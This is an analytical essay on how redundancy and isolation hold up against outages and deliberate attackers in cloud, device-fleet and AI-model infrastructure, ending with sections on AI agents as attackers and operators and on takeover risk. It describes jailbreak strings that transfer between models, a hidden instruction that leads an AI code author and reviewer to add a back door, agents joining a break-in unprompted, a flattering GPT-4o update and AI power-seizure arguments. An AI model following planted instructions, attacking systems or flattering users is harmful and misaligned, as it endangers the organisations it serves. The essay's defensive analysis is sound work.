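In Khaleej Times' *Can businesses rely on cloud services after Microsoft's global outage?* (2026), the investor Philip Ma made the general point that a second application gives limited protection if it relies on the same unavailable systems. There were two more examples in banking in the same weeks. Revolut and Lloyds both had trouble when Google lost power in one London zone on 20 October, so a customer who kept accounts at both as a precaution may have found neither working properly. CityNews reported that a hardware fault in a JPMorgan Chase data centre on 16 November delayed access to accounts and payments at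 several American banks.

Suppliers rarely publish a full list of what they depend on. A customer can find some shared dependencies by blocking one supplier for an afternoon and seeing what else stops working.

### Routing requests between AI models

Companies that use hosted AI models often send their requests through a router, a program that selects the model for each request. Suppose the hospital uses a model to summarize patients' notes.

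1. The records program sends the notes to the router.
2. The router passes them to the first model on its list.
3. If the model returns an error, or nothing within 30 seconds, the router tries once more.
4. If that fails too, the router sends the notes to the second model, which is called fallback.
5. After several failures in a row, the router stops trying the first model for a few minutes.

A router can also send easy requests to a cheap model and difficult ones to an expensive one, which is often why companies install it.

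If each model is available 99.5% of the time and they fail independently, one model is down for about 44 hours a year, and both are down at once for about 13 minutes. But every request passes through the router, and if the router works 99.9% of the time, the hospital is without a model for about nine hours a year, nearly all because of the router. The router also sees every patient's notes and holds the login keys for both providers, so an intruder would rather capture it than either model.

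The second model has to be ready. It may need differently worded instructions, and its provider has to allow the hospital enough requests to carry the full load while many other customers are also switching. Even two models from one company can accept different settings. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) notes that GPT-5 accepted "minimal" reasoning effort, which OpenAI's newer Terra and Luna models don't list. An untested fallback may therefore return an error too.

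With fallback, the router switches to the second provider when the first returns errors or doesn't respond. If someone captures the first provider and makes its model leave drug allergies out of the hospital's summaries, the summaries still arrive on time and look normal, so the router keeps using that provider. An intruder who has captured the second provider could also overload the first, so that the router sends the hospital's requests to the model the intruder controls.

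### Do different models make the same mistakes?

To catch bad answers, the hospital could ask both models and have a person review the case when they disagree. That doubles the cost of each summary, and it helps only to the extent that the models make errors independently.

Programs written separately can still fail on the same inputs, a problem software engineers found long before language models. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of a program from the same specification. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million test cases. In 1,255 cases two or more versions failed together, far more than independent mistakes would produce. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

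Language models show the same tendency. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a job-applicant screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. But the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures, so a customer who buys the best model from each of two companies can expect them to share many errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

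The effect on the hospital's cross-check can be large. Suppose each model gets 10% of four-option questions wrong. If the errors were independent, and each model picked among the three wrong options at random, both would give the same wrong answer on about 0.33% of questions. Now suppose the second model errs on half of the questions the first gets wrong, and that when both are wrong they agree 60% of the time. Both would then give the same wrong answer on 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 3% of questions, nine times as many, and nobody would call a person because the models agree. The 60% comes from Kim and colleagues, but the 10% and the half are invented, and a summary can be wrong in many more ways than a four-option question.

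Leaderboard errors are accidental, and the older evidence on deliberate attacks is mixed. In 2023 Zou and colleagues built strings of text that made open models obey harmful requests, then tried them on other models. The strings worked in up to 84% of attempts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but in about 2% on Anthropic's Claude. Developers have since changed their models and defences, so these numbers no longer describe current products. But the results suggest that one malicious document could deceive several models at once, and that a second maker's model might still resist it.

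Two models can also be related without the customer knowing. Cursor, an editor in which AI models help programmers write code, offers its own model, Composer 2. Cursor built it on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*. A programmer who used Kimi to check Composer's work would have been checking it with a related model.

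### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government's order of 12 June 2026 came three days after Fable 5 went on sale. It followed a report in which Amazon researchers got around the model's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic cut off all users, not just foreign nationals, because it could not reliably check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

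Customers had no notice. In Anthropic's own products, new sessions started on the user's default model or on Opus 4.8, an older Claude model that the order did not cover. Sessions already running on Fable 5 and requests to it from customers' programs ended with an error, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). A hospital whose router listed Opus 4.8 as its second choice could have carried on within seconds without a second provider, while one whose program named only Fable 5 would have had to change the program first.

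Buying Fable 5 through a different cloud did not help, because every seller depended on Anthropic for the model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offered it, but their customers had to wait longer after Anthropic restored it on its own platform on 1 July.

Another company's model could have done much of the work. Anthropic tested eight models, made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot, and found that all of them could write the demonstration attack that Fable 5 wrote in the Amazon report. But Anthropic had an interest in showing that its model was not unusually dangerous, and a test on a few vulnerabilities is weak evidence about other kinds of work. Customers who had chosen Fable 5 for a task because no other model was good enough could only wait.

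Fable 5 came back slightly changed, with a new filter that blocks the technique in the report but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic tells the user and sends the blocked request to Opus 4.8, so falling back to another model is now part of the product for some programmers.

A customer outside the United States that has contracts with both Anthropic and OpenAI is still exposed to the US government, which can order both companies to stop serving it. According to am.ee, Britain's minister for AI said the suspension had affected British customers and raised the issue of technological sovereignty. Chinese models are the obvious alternative, but they carry political risk too. UA.News reports that Cursor told two US House committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models, and that the committees' report recommended banning them from federal systems.

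### OpenAI and Cursor

Companies can also withdraw a model over a business dispute. SpaceX, which owns the model maker xAI, completed its purchase of the code editor Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would end its contract to supply models to Cursor. OpenAI had a limited time to cancel after a change of owner, and it set the cutoff for 12 November, the longest notice the contract allowed. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because other companies owned by Elon Musk had broken them. Until the cutoff, programmers could keep using the OpenAI models already in Cursor but would get no new ones.

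Cursor users had 76 days to choose among the three alternatives listed in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026). They could buy access from OpenAI directly and enter their own key in Cursor, which worked for chat and supervised programming tasks but not for automatic code completion, cloud agents or Cursor's command-line tool. They could also install OpenAI's own programming assistant as an extension inside Cursor, or pick another model from Cursor's menu.

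Most Cursor users would have noticed little from losing OpenAI's models. Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell put OpenAI's share of Cursor's traffic at about 5%, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). He had a reason to play down the loss, but Cursor had offered models from several companies from early on. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reported that Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor.

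OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. On 12 November it extended access without setting a new cutoff date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. The editor, now called Grok Build, offers the whole GPT-6 family, and the agreement adds protections on how customers use the models' output, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*. Neither company has explained the protections in detail.

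A programmer who had switched from OpenAI's models to Claude or Grok might have become more reliant on SpaceX. Clubic relays a TechCrunch report that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for data centres. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that Reflection, which makes open models, also rents from SpaceX for $150 million a month, and that either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice after the first three months. Competing models can therefore depend on the same data-centre supplier, which also makes a model itself.

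### Planned retirements

The most common interruption is the scheduled withdrawal of old models by their developers. Customers who haven't switched by the withdrawal date lose the model, just as they would if someone had cut them off.

| Interruption | Notice | What happens to a request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, 12 June 2026 | None | An error |
| OpenAI's models in Cursor, planned for 12 November 2026 | 76 days | Nothing changed in the end |
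| GPT-5 and o3, 11 December 2026 | Six months | An error |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, 1 December 2026 | At least 18 days | A newer model answers |

TecAdmin calculates that customers who follow OpenAI's advice on replacing GPT-5 mini will pay four times as much for the text they send and two and a half times as much for the answers. A model that a customer has adapted with its own examples stops working on the same day as the model it is based on, so a hospital that had trained GPT-5 mini to write discharge letters in its house style would have to repeat the training on the replacement.

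When Google retires a model, it sends requests for that model to a newer one. The requests still work, but answers, speed and price all change, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). The router switches to a model that the hospital has already tested when it receives an error, so a silent replacement doesn't trigger the switch. The first sign of trouble may be a doctor noticing that the summaries read differently.

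## Do safeguards built for accidents hold against a deliberate attacker?

Engineers designed most of the practices in the earlier sections for accidents, and many of them protect only partly against a deliberate attacker. For example, a router that switches AI models only when it gets an error protects a hospital from an outage, but not from someone who quietly alters the model. Such safeguards still work against attackers who are easy to notice or have limited powers, but they do little against a patient attacker or one who controls the account that configures them.

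### Four assumptions about failures

Engineers who isolate faults usually assume that failures happen at random, are visible, and don't adapt to the defence or exploit the safeguards. An attacker can violate each of these assumptions.

Engineers can calculate a system's reliability from that of its parts, at least partly because they can assume that the parts fail randomly and independently. *The Intersection of Security and Reliability*, the opening chapter of Google's book on secure and reliable systems, warns that the security of a combined system is harder to assess. If two servers run software with the same hole, an attacker who can break into one can break into the other, so the second server adds almost no security.

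Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, call this the main objection to relying on redundancy for security. They reply that the benefit depends on how often the defences fail together, and that designers can make this less frequent by making the defences different from one another. In experiments, separately written programs were much more reliable on average when combined than alone, even though they shared some mistakes.

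An accidental failure, such as a crashed laptop, is easy to notice, but an intruder tries to stay hidden. NIST's *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* notes that intruders can go undetected for months or years, and that their victims may never find them. NIST therefore recommends several techniques that work even against an unnoticed intruder, such as dividing a network in advance and regularly rebuilding machines from a trusted copy. Rebuilding doesn't help if the copy contains the intruder's code.

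The SolarWinds backdoor of 2020 stayed dormant for up to two weeks before it fetched its first commands, according to an analysis on Google Cloud's website. iTnews' *Microsoft details "incredible effort" to hide by SolarWinds hackers* reports that Microsoft's researchers put the delay at two weeks or more. A customer who tested the update for a day or two would probably have seen nothing wrong. ExtraHop's *Taxonomy of SUNBURST DNS Abuse Tactics* says the delay kept the backdoor hidden during testing and deployment. The backdoor also looked for antivirus and forensic tools so that it could avoid them.

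The attackers then chose their targets carefully and built separate tools for each one. In an early analysis of more than 1,000 target names, the security company Kaspersky identified two organizations that the attackers had marked as valuable, a government body and a telecommunications company (Global Security Mag, *Kaspersky shares initial analysis into the Sunburst malware*). The count was partial, but attackers this selective can escape random checks. A malicious system image sent to only 50 Pixel phones would probably escape them too.

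People can also mistake an intruder's work for a colleague's. Google describes a test in which people playing attackers plugged a wireless device into an open port in a data centre, which let them get further into the internal network from outside the building. When they came back for the device, they found that a technician had neatly tied down its cables, apparently assuming it belonged there.

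Accidental failures don't adapt to a system's defences, but NIST describes capable attackers as people who do, and who try repeatedly over a long period and take advantage of other trouble, such as a natural disaster. Google warns that an attacker may also push a system towards its less secure backup. Suppose a hospital's backup system runs six-week-old software to avoid recent bugs, so it lacks the fix for a security hole that the vendor released last week. An attacker who knows about the hole could overload the main system until the hospital switches to the backup. Google suggests making the backup more secure than the main system, so that an attacker gains nothing by forcing the switch. That is difficult when the backup is reliable partly because it changes less often.

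**Unlike an accident, an attacker can exploit the safeguard itself.** O'Reilly gives the example of an electronic lock that opens when the power fails so that people can leave the building. A burglar who can cut the power can use the same feature to get in.

An attacker can also trigger automatic defences on purpose. If a hospital's network cuts off any ward whose laptops seem infected, an intruder could disconnect all 20 wards by making them all seem infected. Google recommends that servers detect their own problems, because an attacker might fake an outside signal and force a whole fleet offline. It also suggests a change budget, which lets an automatic system make a limited number of changes before a person has to approve more. With a budget of two wards an hour, a false alarm would cut off two wards before someone looked into it. But if five wards were really infected, three would stay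 connected until that person approved more changes.

### A fleet of 100,000 devices

The company with 100,000 devices from the first section can show how much each safeguard contributes. Suppose it sends out changes in four waves.

| Wave | Share of devices | Devices in the wave | Total reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 5% | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| 3 | 20% | 20,000 | 26,000 |
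| 4 | 74% | 74,000 | 100,000 |

A bad update that crashes laptops reaches at most 6,000 devices if staff stop it during the second wave. An attacker's program that does nothing until the last wave is over reaches all 100,000. An erase order from someone who can skip the waves also reaches all 100,000, but much faster.

The company then adds three safeguards, one at a time.

1. **Cells.** It divides the fleet into 20 cells of 5,000 devices, each with its own console and administrators. A stolen login for one cell now reaches 5,000 devices. The bad update still reaches 6,000 and the delayed program 100,000, because every cell gets its software from the same release system.
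2. **A second approver.** One stolen login can no longer erase anything, unless it can also appoint approvers. Someone who captures the identity provider can sign in as both approvers in all 20 cells. Approvers would probably let the delayed program through as well, because it would look like an ordinary update.
3. **A local veto.** On 10,000 devices, spread evenly across the waves, nothing happens until someone at the site agrees, and the central console can't change that. The bad update now reaches 5,400 devices, and an erase order from a captured identity provider reaches 90,000. The delayed program could still reach every device, since staff at the sites would have little reason to refuse an update that had run elsewhere for weeks without trouble.

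| Safeguards | Bad update, stopped in the second wave | Erase order, one stolen login | Erase order, captured identity provider | Program that waits until after the last wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waves only | 6,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Waves and cells | 6,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Waves, cells and a second approver | 6,000 | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| All of these and a 10% local veto | 5,400 | 0 | 90,000 | Up to 100,000 |

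The figures count every device equally, although a spy might want only the cell with the directors' laptops. The location of the surviving devices matters too. If each of the company's 1,000 offices has ten devices with a veto, every office will have some working computers the next morning, whereas keeping all 10,000 at headquarters would leave the other offices with none.

How worthwhile the waves seem also depends on whether one looks at the average year or the worst one. Suppose the company gets a bad update once a year and suffers a capture that reaches the whole fleet once in 50 years. Without waves, it loses an average of 100,000 devices a year to bad updates and 2,000 to capture. With waves, it loses 6,000 to bad updates and still loses 2,000 to capture. The waves prevent about 92% of the average damage, but the worst case is still the loss of the whole fleet. Capture's share of the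 average damage rises from 2% to 25%.

Nobody knows how often capture happens. Littlewood and Strigini say that past data can help predict vandalism by large crowds but are almost useless for one-off attacks by hostile governments. They argue that rough probabilities are still useful for comparing designs if the comparison holds over a wide range of values. The comparison here meets that condition. If capture happened once in ten years, the waves would still prevent about 85% of the average damage, and the worst case would still be damage to the whole fleet.

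### Do the practices help, or do they give false assurance?

Engineers who think these practices help against attackers claim only modest benefits. Google's engineers argue that even a compartment with gaps is useful, because an intruder looking for a gap may make a mistake that gives them away, and searching gives staff time to respond.

Some evidence comes from App Engine, a Google service that runs customers' programs. Google assumed that some of its defences would fail, so it put several layers around each program. The outer layer stopped any program that made an unexpected request to the operating system, and alerted staff. Over five years, the team found a few cases in which someone had exploited a weakness in the software that ran the programs, and the layers contained every intrusion. The intruders turned out to be security researchers, so the layers worked against skilled outsiders,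 but the cases don't show how they would have performed against someone who could reconfigure them.

Some of the security also takes little extra work. O'Reilly notes that an approval rule guards against both dishonest employees and mistakes. O'Reilly's *Building and Delivering* claims more broadly that most of what makes software secure also makes it good software. Adkins and colleagues add that criminals tend to choose the easiest target, so making a system harder to attack may send them elsewhere. A government is less likely to give up, but the more effort it has to make, the more likely someone is to catch it and warn other victims.

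The practices can also leave parts of a system usable after an attack. Maersk rebuilt its directory from the one copy that was offline, in Ghana, and Ukrainian electricity workers closed their breakers by hand. The attackers' commands could not reach the offline copy or the manual controls.

The opposing argument is that a single authority may configure all of a company's many safeguards. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Zero Trust in the Cloud*, an attacker who gains control-plane access can carry out large attacks that attract little notice, switch off logging, and rewrite policies. The group concludes that companies should treat the control plane as their main security boundary.

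CNCF's *AI sandboxing is having its Kubernetes moment* (2026) gives the example of Kubernetes, a widely used system that runs programs in separate containers on many machines. Kubernetes can recover automatically when a container or a whole machine fails. But the containers on a machine usually share its kernel with each other and with the programs that watch for intruders. An attacker who exploits a kernel flaw can take over every container on the machine and stop the monitors from detecting the attack.

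According to O'Reilly, an attacker took over the administrative tools of the code-hosting company Code Spaces in 2014 and deleted all its data, including the backups, and the company was out of business within hours. The backups might have saved Code Spaces from a broken disk, but the attacker could delete them with the same tools as everything else.

In *Schneider on Security*, the computer scientist Fred Schneider advises designers to decide on the threats before the defences, because otherwise they may defend against the wrong adversary. For example, a company that started rolling out updates in waves after a bad update might tell its directors that the fleet is safe from sabotage, and this false assurance might lead them to refuse to pay for an offline backup. NIST also cautions that diversity among products can be "more apparent than real" when they rely on the same software libraries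 or infrastructure, and that poorly managed redundancy gives attackers more to attack.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they have different attackers in mind. The safeguards help against an outsider, a thief with one login, or an employee acting alone, but most of them fail together against someone who holds the whole control plane. That kind of attacker is probably less common than the others.

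Google has accepted part of the criticism in its design. Each location has its own copy of the system that starts programs, and machines there accept programs only from that copy. Google's engineers explain that a single central system would be a valuable target. However, Google also sends every machine a list of the locations it should trust, and someone who could change that list might be able to make every machine accept a false location or reject the real ones. Sharing a list is still better than sharing a console. The list presumably changes rarely, so Google could require several approvals and a day's delay for each change, which would be impractical for a console that staff use all day.

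Littlewood and Strigini also suggest making each layer strongest against the threats most likely to get through the others. A company that already has four waves would gain little protection from a fifth, because a quiet program would pass through that one too. An independent rebuild of the software or an offline backup would probably add more.

A company can check for false assurance by listing who can switch off each safeguard. If one administrator's login can change the waves, the approvers and the alarms, those three amount to a single safeguard if that login is stolen. The table below makes this comparison for the main practices. "After capture" means that someone controls the central system with its highest ordinary powers.

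| Practice | What it contains in an accident | What remains reachable after capture | Who can switch it off | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | A fault in one cell, unless the cells share a defect or take over one another's traffic | Every cell, through the shared control plane or release system | The vendor's control-plane administrators | Spare capacity and upkeep for each cell |
| Regional isolation | Fires, power cuts and many software faults | Every region that accepts the same login, but usually not other partitions | Administrators of the global identity and settings services | Duplicate servers, data transfer and practice in switching |
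| Staged rollouts | Faults that cause symptoms early | Every device, through the fast path or a delayed program | Whoever runs the release system | Later security fixes |
| Multi-party authorization | One person's mistake, if the approver notices it | Everything, if the captor controls the approvers' logins or the rule | Whoever appoints the approvers or runs the identity provider | Delays and tired approvers |
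| Narrow signing keys | A failed key replacement, which locks out only that key's users | Everything the identity provider can sign for | The identity provider's operator | Many more keys to replace on time |
| Separate administration network | Loss of access to equipment when the main network fails | Every device that takes orders from that network | Network administrators | A second network, extra computers and lockouts |
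| Public release logs and reproducible builds | A wrong file, if someone compares it with the log or a rebuild | Machines that don't check, and all machines if the malicious release is in the log and nobody recognizes it | The vendor, if its own software does the checking | Witnesses, monitors and rebuilding |
| Local veto | A bad update, at sites that wait | Sites that accept the change, or every site if the veto is a vendor's setting | The site, or the vendor if it stores the setting | Later security fixes and staff time |
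| Offline capability | An outage at the vendor | Copies that reconnect or install the vendor's updates | The customer, or the vendor through a licence check | Local staff, backups and often fewer features |
| Second provider | The failure of one provider | Whatever the captured provider can read, and both providers if they share a login | Whoever controls a login or router that both providers share | Duplicate bills and a second place to steal data from |

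## What changes when the attacker or the operator is an AI system?

AI attackers work quickly and can try many targets at once, which weakens any safeguard that relies on people noticing a problem. When AI systems do the administrators' work, a single error or intruder can produce both approvals for an action that requires two. Some researchers also fear that a very small group using AI, or an AI system itself, could take over a country.

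### The attack on Chainalysis

Chainalysis makes software that traces cryptocurrency payments. Exchanges and banks use it to spot stolen money, and police use it in investigations. On 30 October 2026 the company announced that outsiders had used "offensive agentic techniques" to get into its systems and internal tools, according to Help Net Security's *Chainalysis breached using "offensive agentic techniques"* (2026). The phrase refers to AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps without waiting for a person.

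The company first reported that the intruder had taken names, email addresses and job roles, and it had no sign that anyone had taken login tokens. By 4 November it had found that the intruder had obtained live tokens and password hashes (scrambled versions of passwords) for every user, according to Cybernews' *Chainalysis cyberattack exposes usernames, password hashes, and authentication tokens*.

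Chainalysis took several products and its login page offline. The Hacker News' *Chainalysis Breach Exposes All Users' Credentials, Forces Shutdown of Key Services* (2026) reported that customers could not reset their passwords at first. To get back in, they had to send Chainalysis the IP addresses of trusted machines, then replace their passwords and the keys their programs used.

One break-in at the vendor thus exposed the logins of all its customers' staff. Chainalysis also keeps records that link cryptocurrency addresses to their owners, and someone able to edit them might have made stolen money look clean or an innocent person's money look stolen. The company found no evidence that anyone had done so.

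The case provides little information about AI, however. The Block's *Chainalysis says hacker using 'offensive agentic techniques' accessed its customers' names* (2026) reported that Chainalysis did not explain what the agents did or when it detected them, and declined to answer further questions.

### Attacks that take minutes

The Hacker News also described a wider campaign in which attackers used AI agents to search public code for passwords and keys that programmers had left there by mistake. In at least one case, an agent went from that search to copying data out of an Azure Key Vault, a service in which companies store their secrets, in five minutes. The agent began with a working key, so it had few defenses to get past. This is a single case, but five minutes is short compared with the delays in earlier sections.

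| Delay | Length | Five-minute thefts that fit into it, one after another |
|---|---|---|
| Between two checks of sign-in records, in the hospital example | 5 minutes | 1 |
| Longest token lifetime that NIST and CISA recommend | 1 hour | 12 |
| Until CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file, July 2024 | 78 minutes | 15 |
| From Cloudflare's first automated alarm to its fix, November 2025 | 2 hours 53 minutes | 34 |

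An AI intruder can act so fast that an alarm a person has to read will often come too late. But speed doesn't help it get past a delay it can't switch off. If a hospital's own key system releases at most 5,000 keys an hour, an AI system can't get them any faster than a human thief. A staged rollout also takes just as long whoever starts it, although a patient agent can avoid doing anything harmful until the last wave.

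Agents may also attack without being asked. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's test agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Many agents at once

An AI attacker's scale may matter more than its speed. Suppose a carefully written phishing message has a 1% chance of fooling any one employee, and the attacker needs only one success. A small human team with time to write to 20 employees has an 18% chance of getting in. AI agents that write to 500 have a 99% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). But about 495 of their messages would fail, and any of those recipients might report the attempt, so the larger attack is also harder to hide.

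Cells lose some of their value for the same reason. If a company has 20 cells with separate administrators, and a team needs a week to break into each, the team needs 20 weeks to capture them all. Twenty groups of agents could do it in one week. Separate logins protect a company partly by making an intruder repeat the work, and software can repeat work with little effort. In the campaign described by The Hacker News, Microsoft found that the agent had signed in to dozens of applications across several tenants.

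Defenders can use agents too. Chainalysis said it was using language models to help review its security. An automated defence can cut off a suspicious login within seconds, but it needs a limit on how much it can change in case an attacker triggers it on purpose.

### When AI writes and approves the changes

Operators are also giving AI systems some of the work of running control planes. After its 2025 outages, Cloudflare wrote engineering rules called the Codex, and it now has AI systems check its entire codebase against them. One rule bans a command that crashes a program when an expected value is missing, except in tests and build scripts. This kind of crash was behind the November outage. When the AI reviewer finds a possible violation, people have to do additional reviews.

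Cloudflare says reviewers would have rejected the changes behind both outages if these rules had been in place. That is plausible, but engineers wrote the rules after they knew what had gone wrong, and the reviewer is most useful against mistakes that someone has already made.

Cloudflare's AI review adds to human review. A company would get much less protection if one AI model wrote a change and another copy of that model approved it. Suppose the author makes ten dangerous mistakes in 10,000 changes, and a reviewer misses one mistake in ten. If the reviewer's misses are unrelated to the author's mistakes, one gets through on average. If the reviewer is a copy that can't detect half of the author's mistakes and misses one in ten of the rest, between five and six get through. These numbers are invented, but even models from different companies share many errors.

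Deliberate attacks make this worse. An intruder might hide an instruction in a document that the author model reads, telling it to add a back door. If the reviewer reads the same document, it may follow the instruction too. An approval rule that counts accounts would not detect this, because the two copies can sign in under different names.

An AI code reviewer is also a small control plane. At Cloudflare, engineers propose new standards, and each approved proposal becomes a rule for the agents that review the company's code. Anyone who could edit those rules directly, or replace the model, could change how the company reviews all of it.

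Human reviewers may not keep up if they must approve every change. If AI systems write 1,000 changes a day and a careful review takes 15 minutes, the company needs about 31 full-time reviewers. It could reserve human review for changes that affect the safeguards, such as the rollout system, the list of approvers and the review rules. AI systems could write and approve most other changes, as long as those still go out in waves.

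### A new model is an update for everyone

A provider can change a hosted AI model without customers installing anything. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the evening of 27 April to reduce the problem. The next day it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

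OpenAI first tried the update that made ChatGPT more flattering on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. The company admitted in May 2025 that it had released the update even though some expert testers felt something was slightly off. It had no test for flattery before release. The canary release missed the problem because it measured success by user approval, which flattery tends to raise. A malicious change could pass in the same way if it made the answers more pleasant.

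The repair also showed how quickly an operator can change a model's behaviour. In one evening, new standing instructions can change the answers that millions of people get, without modifying the model itself. Someone who captured this route could use it just as quickly, for example to make an assistant recommend one company's medicines.

Developers now release their most capable models in stages. OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations on 3 September 2026, and planned to open it to paying ChatGPT users and businesses over the following days. The company restricted the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

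These stages differ from a canary release because the developer selects early users partly by how far it trusts them. This limits misuse but is a poor way to find faults that affect other users. If a model writes unsafe hospital discharge letters, early users at security companies might never notice. To find that fault, the developer would need to include some hospitals in an early wave and have people check the letters.

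### What do the laboratories say about their own controls?

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards or permission. The main AI companies say they restrict copying, but outsiders mostly can't verify this.

OpenAI wrote in 2024 that several people must approve access to the storage that holds its research models' weights, and that some sensitive permissions are temporary. Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls in May 2025, including two-person approval for access to weights and a list of programs allowed to run on employees' machines. Neither company published figures on attempts these controls had stopped. Anthropic also said the standard it was applying did not cover the most capable attackers, such as state programmes that specifically target the company.

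Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At 100 megabits a second, copying a model the size of Kimi K3, about 1,400 gigabytes, takes about 31 hours, which gives staff time to notice and cut the connection. The limit works equally well against a dishonest employee or an AI agent because it doesn't depend on recognizing the thief. It does little to protect a small model or a few pages of secret instructions.

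These controls mainly address theft. Someone who can command the model where it is, or change its standing instructions, doesn't need to copy it. Two approvers who report to the same manager may also find it hard to refuse that manager's orders. An AI agent that works with its user's login can approve whatever the user can. Companies can prevent this by giving agents their own accounts and barring those accounts from approving anything.

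### Does concentration make a takeover easier?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argued in 2025 that advanced AI could help a small group seize power, even in an established democracy. Dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, and those people can refuse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states and economies serve people's interests because they depend on people in this way. It also argues that people could lose that influence without any plot, simply because governments and companies replace them with AI systems that cost less or work faster.

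Applied to control planes, this reasoning has four steps:

1. Anyone who seizes power today needs many people to cooperate.
2. AI systems may come to do much of those people's work.
3. Whoever commands the AI systems would no longer need the people's consent.
4. If a few control planes command most of the AI systems, a plotter needs to capture only those few.

Concentrating control in a few vendors can make a very large loss more likely even when the average loss stays the same. Suppose a country has 200 hospitals, and each computer system that manages hospitals has a 5% chance of capture in a given year, independently of the others. If every hospital has its own system, an intruder captures ten hospitals in an average year and has practically no chance of capturing half of them. If three vendors each manage a third of the hospitals through one system, the average is still ten, but the chance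 of losing at least two vendors, and with them most of the hospitals, is about 0.7%.

Large vendors can usually afford better security than a single hospital. If each vendor's chance of capture is 0.5% instead of 5%, the average loss falls to one hospital a year, and the chance that two vendors are captured in the same year falls to about 1 in 13,000. Concentration may therefore make most years safer while leaving a small chance of a disaster that separate systems would almost rule out.

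The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 supports both sides. According to The Block, the contract the thieves used to empty a wallet had only about 130 lines. Simone Imbrescia, of the security company Immunefi, said the hard part can be getting into a system powerful enough to make simple code devastating. But the companies that issue stablecoins, digital tokens tied to currencies such as the dollar, could freeze their tokens centrally. They froze about $2.8 billion, and the thieves moved other money into forms the issuers couldn't freeze.

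One reply to the takeover argument is that causing damage is much easier than holding power. Maersk and Stryker recovered, and Ukrainian workers restored electricity within hours. A captured control plane gives lasting power only if people can't disconnect it or can't manage without it. This reply is strong today, but it weakens as staff forget how to work by hand and as AI systems replace the people who would do the repairs.

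Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out conflict and organized opposition. People do react to dependence, as the International Criminal Court did when it gave up Microsoft's software, but the court needed months, and a deliberate capture could be over in minutes. Jedlička's objection therefore applies more to a slow loss of influence than to a sudden seizure. Kulveit and colleagues also expect opposition to weaken, because companies that profit from replacing people can use their money to influence politics and culture.

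Davidson questions part of the gradual account in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that AI systems that reliably serve people's interests might make better decisions than people do, so refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. He also asks whether people could deal with the problems as they emerge. A hospital might be safer with a careful AI system managing its devices than with ten tired administrators doing so. But the hospital would also have to trust everyone who could replace that system or rewrite its instructions.
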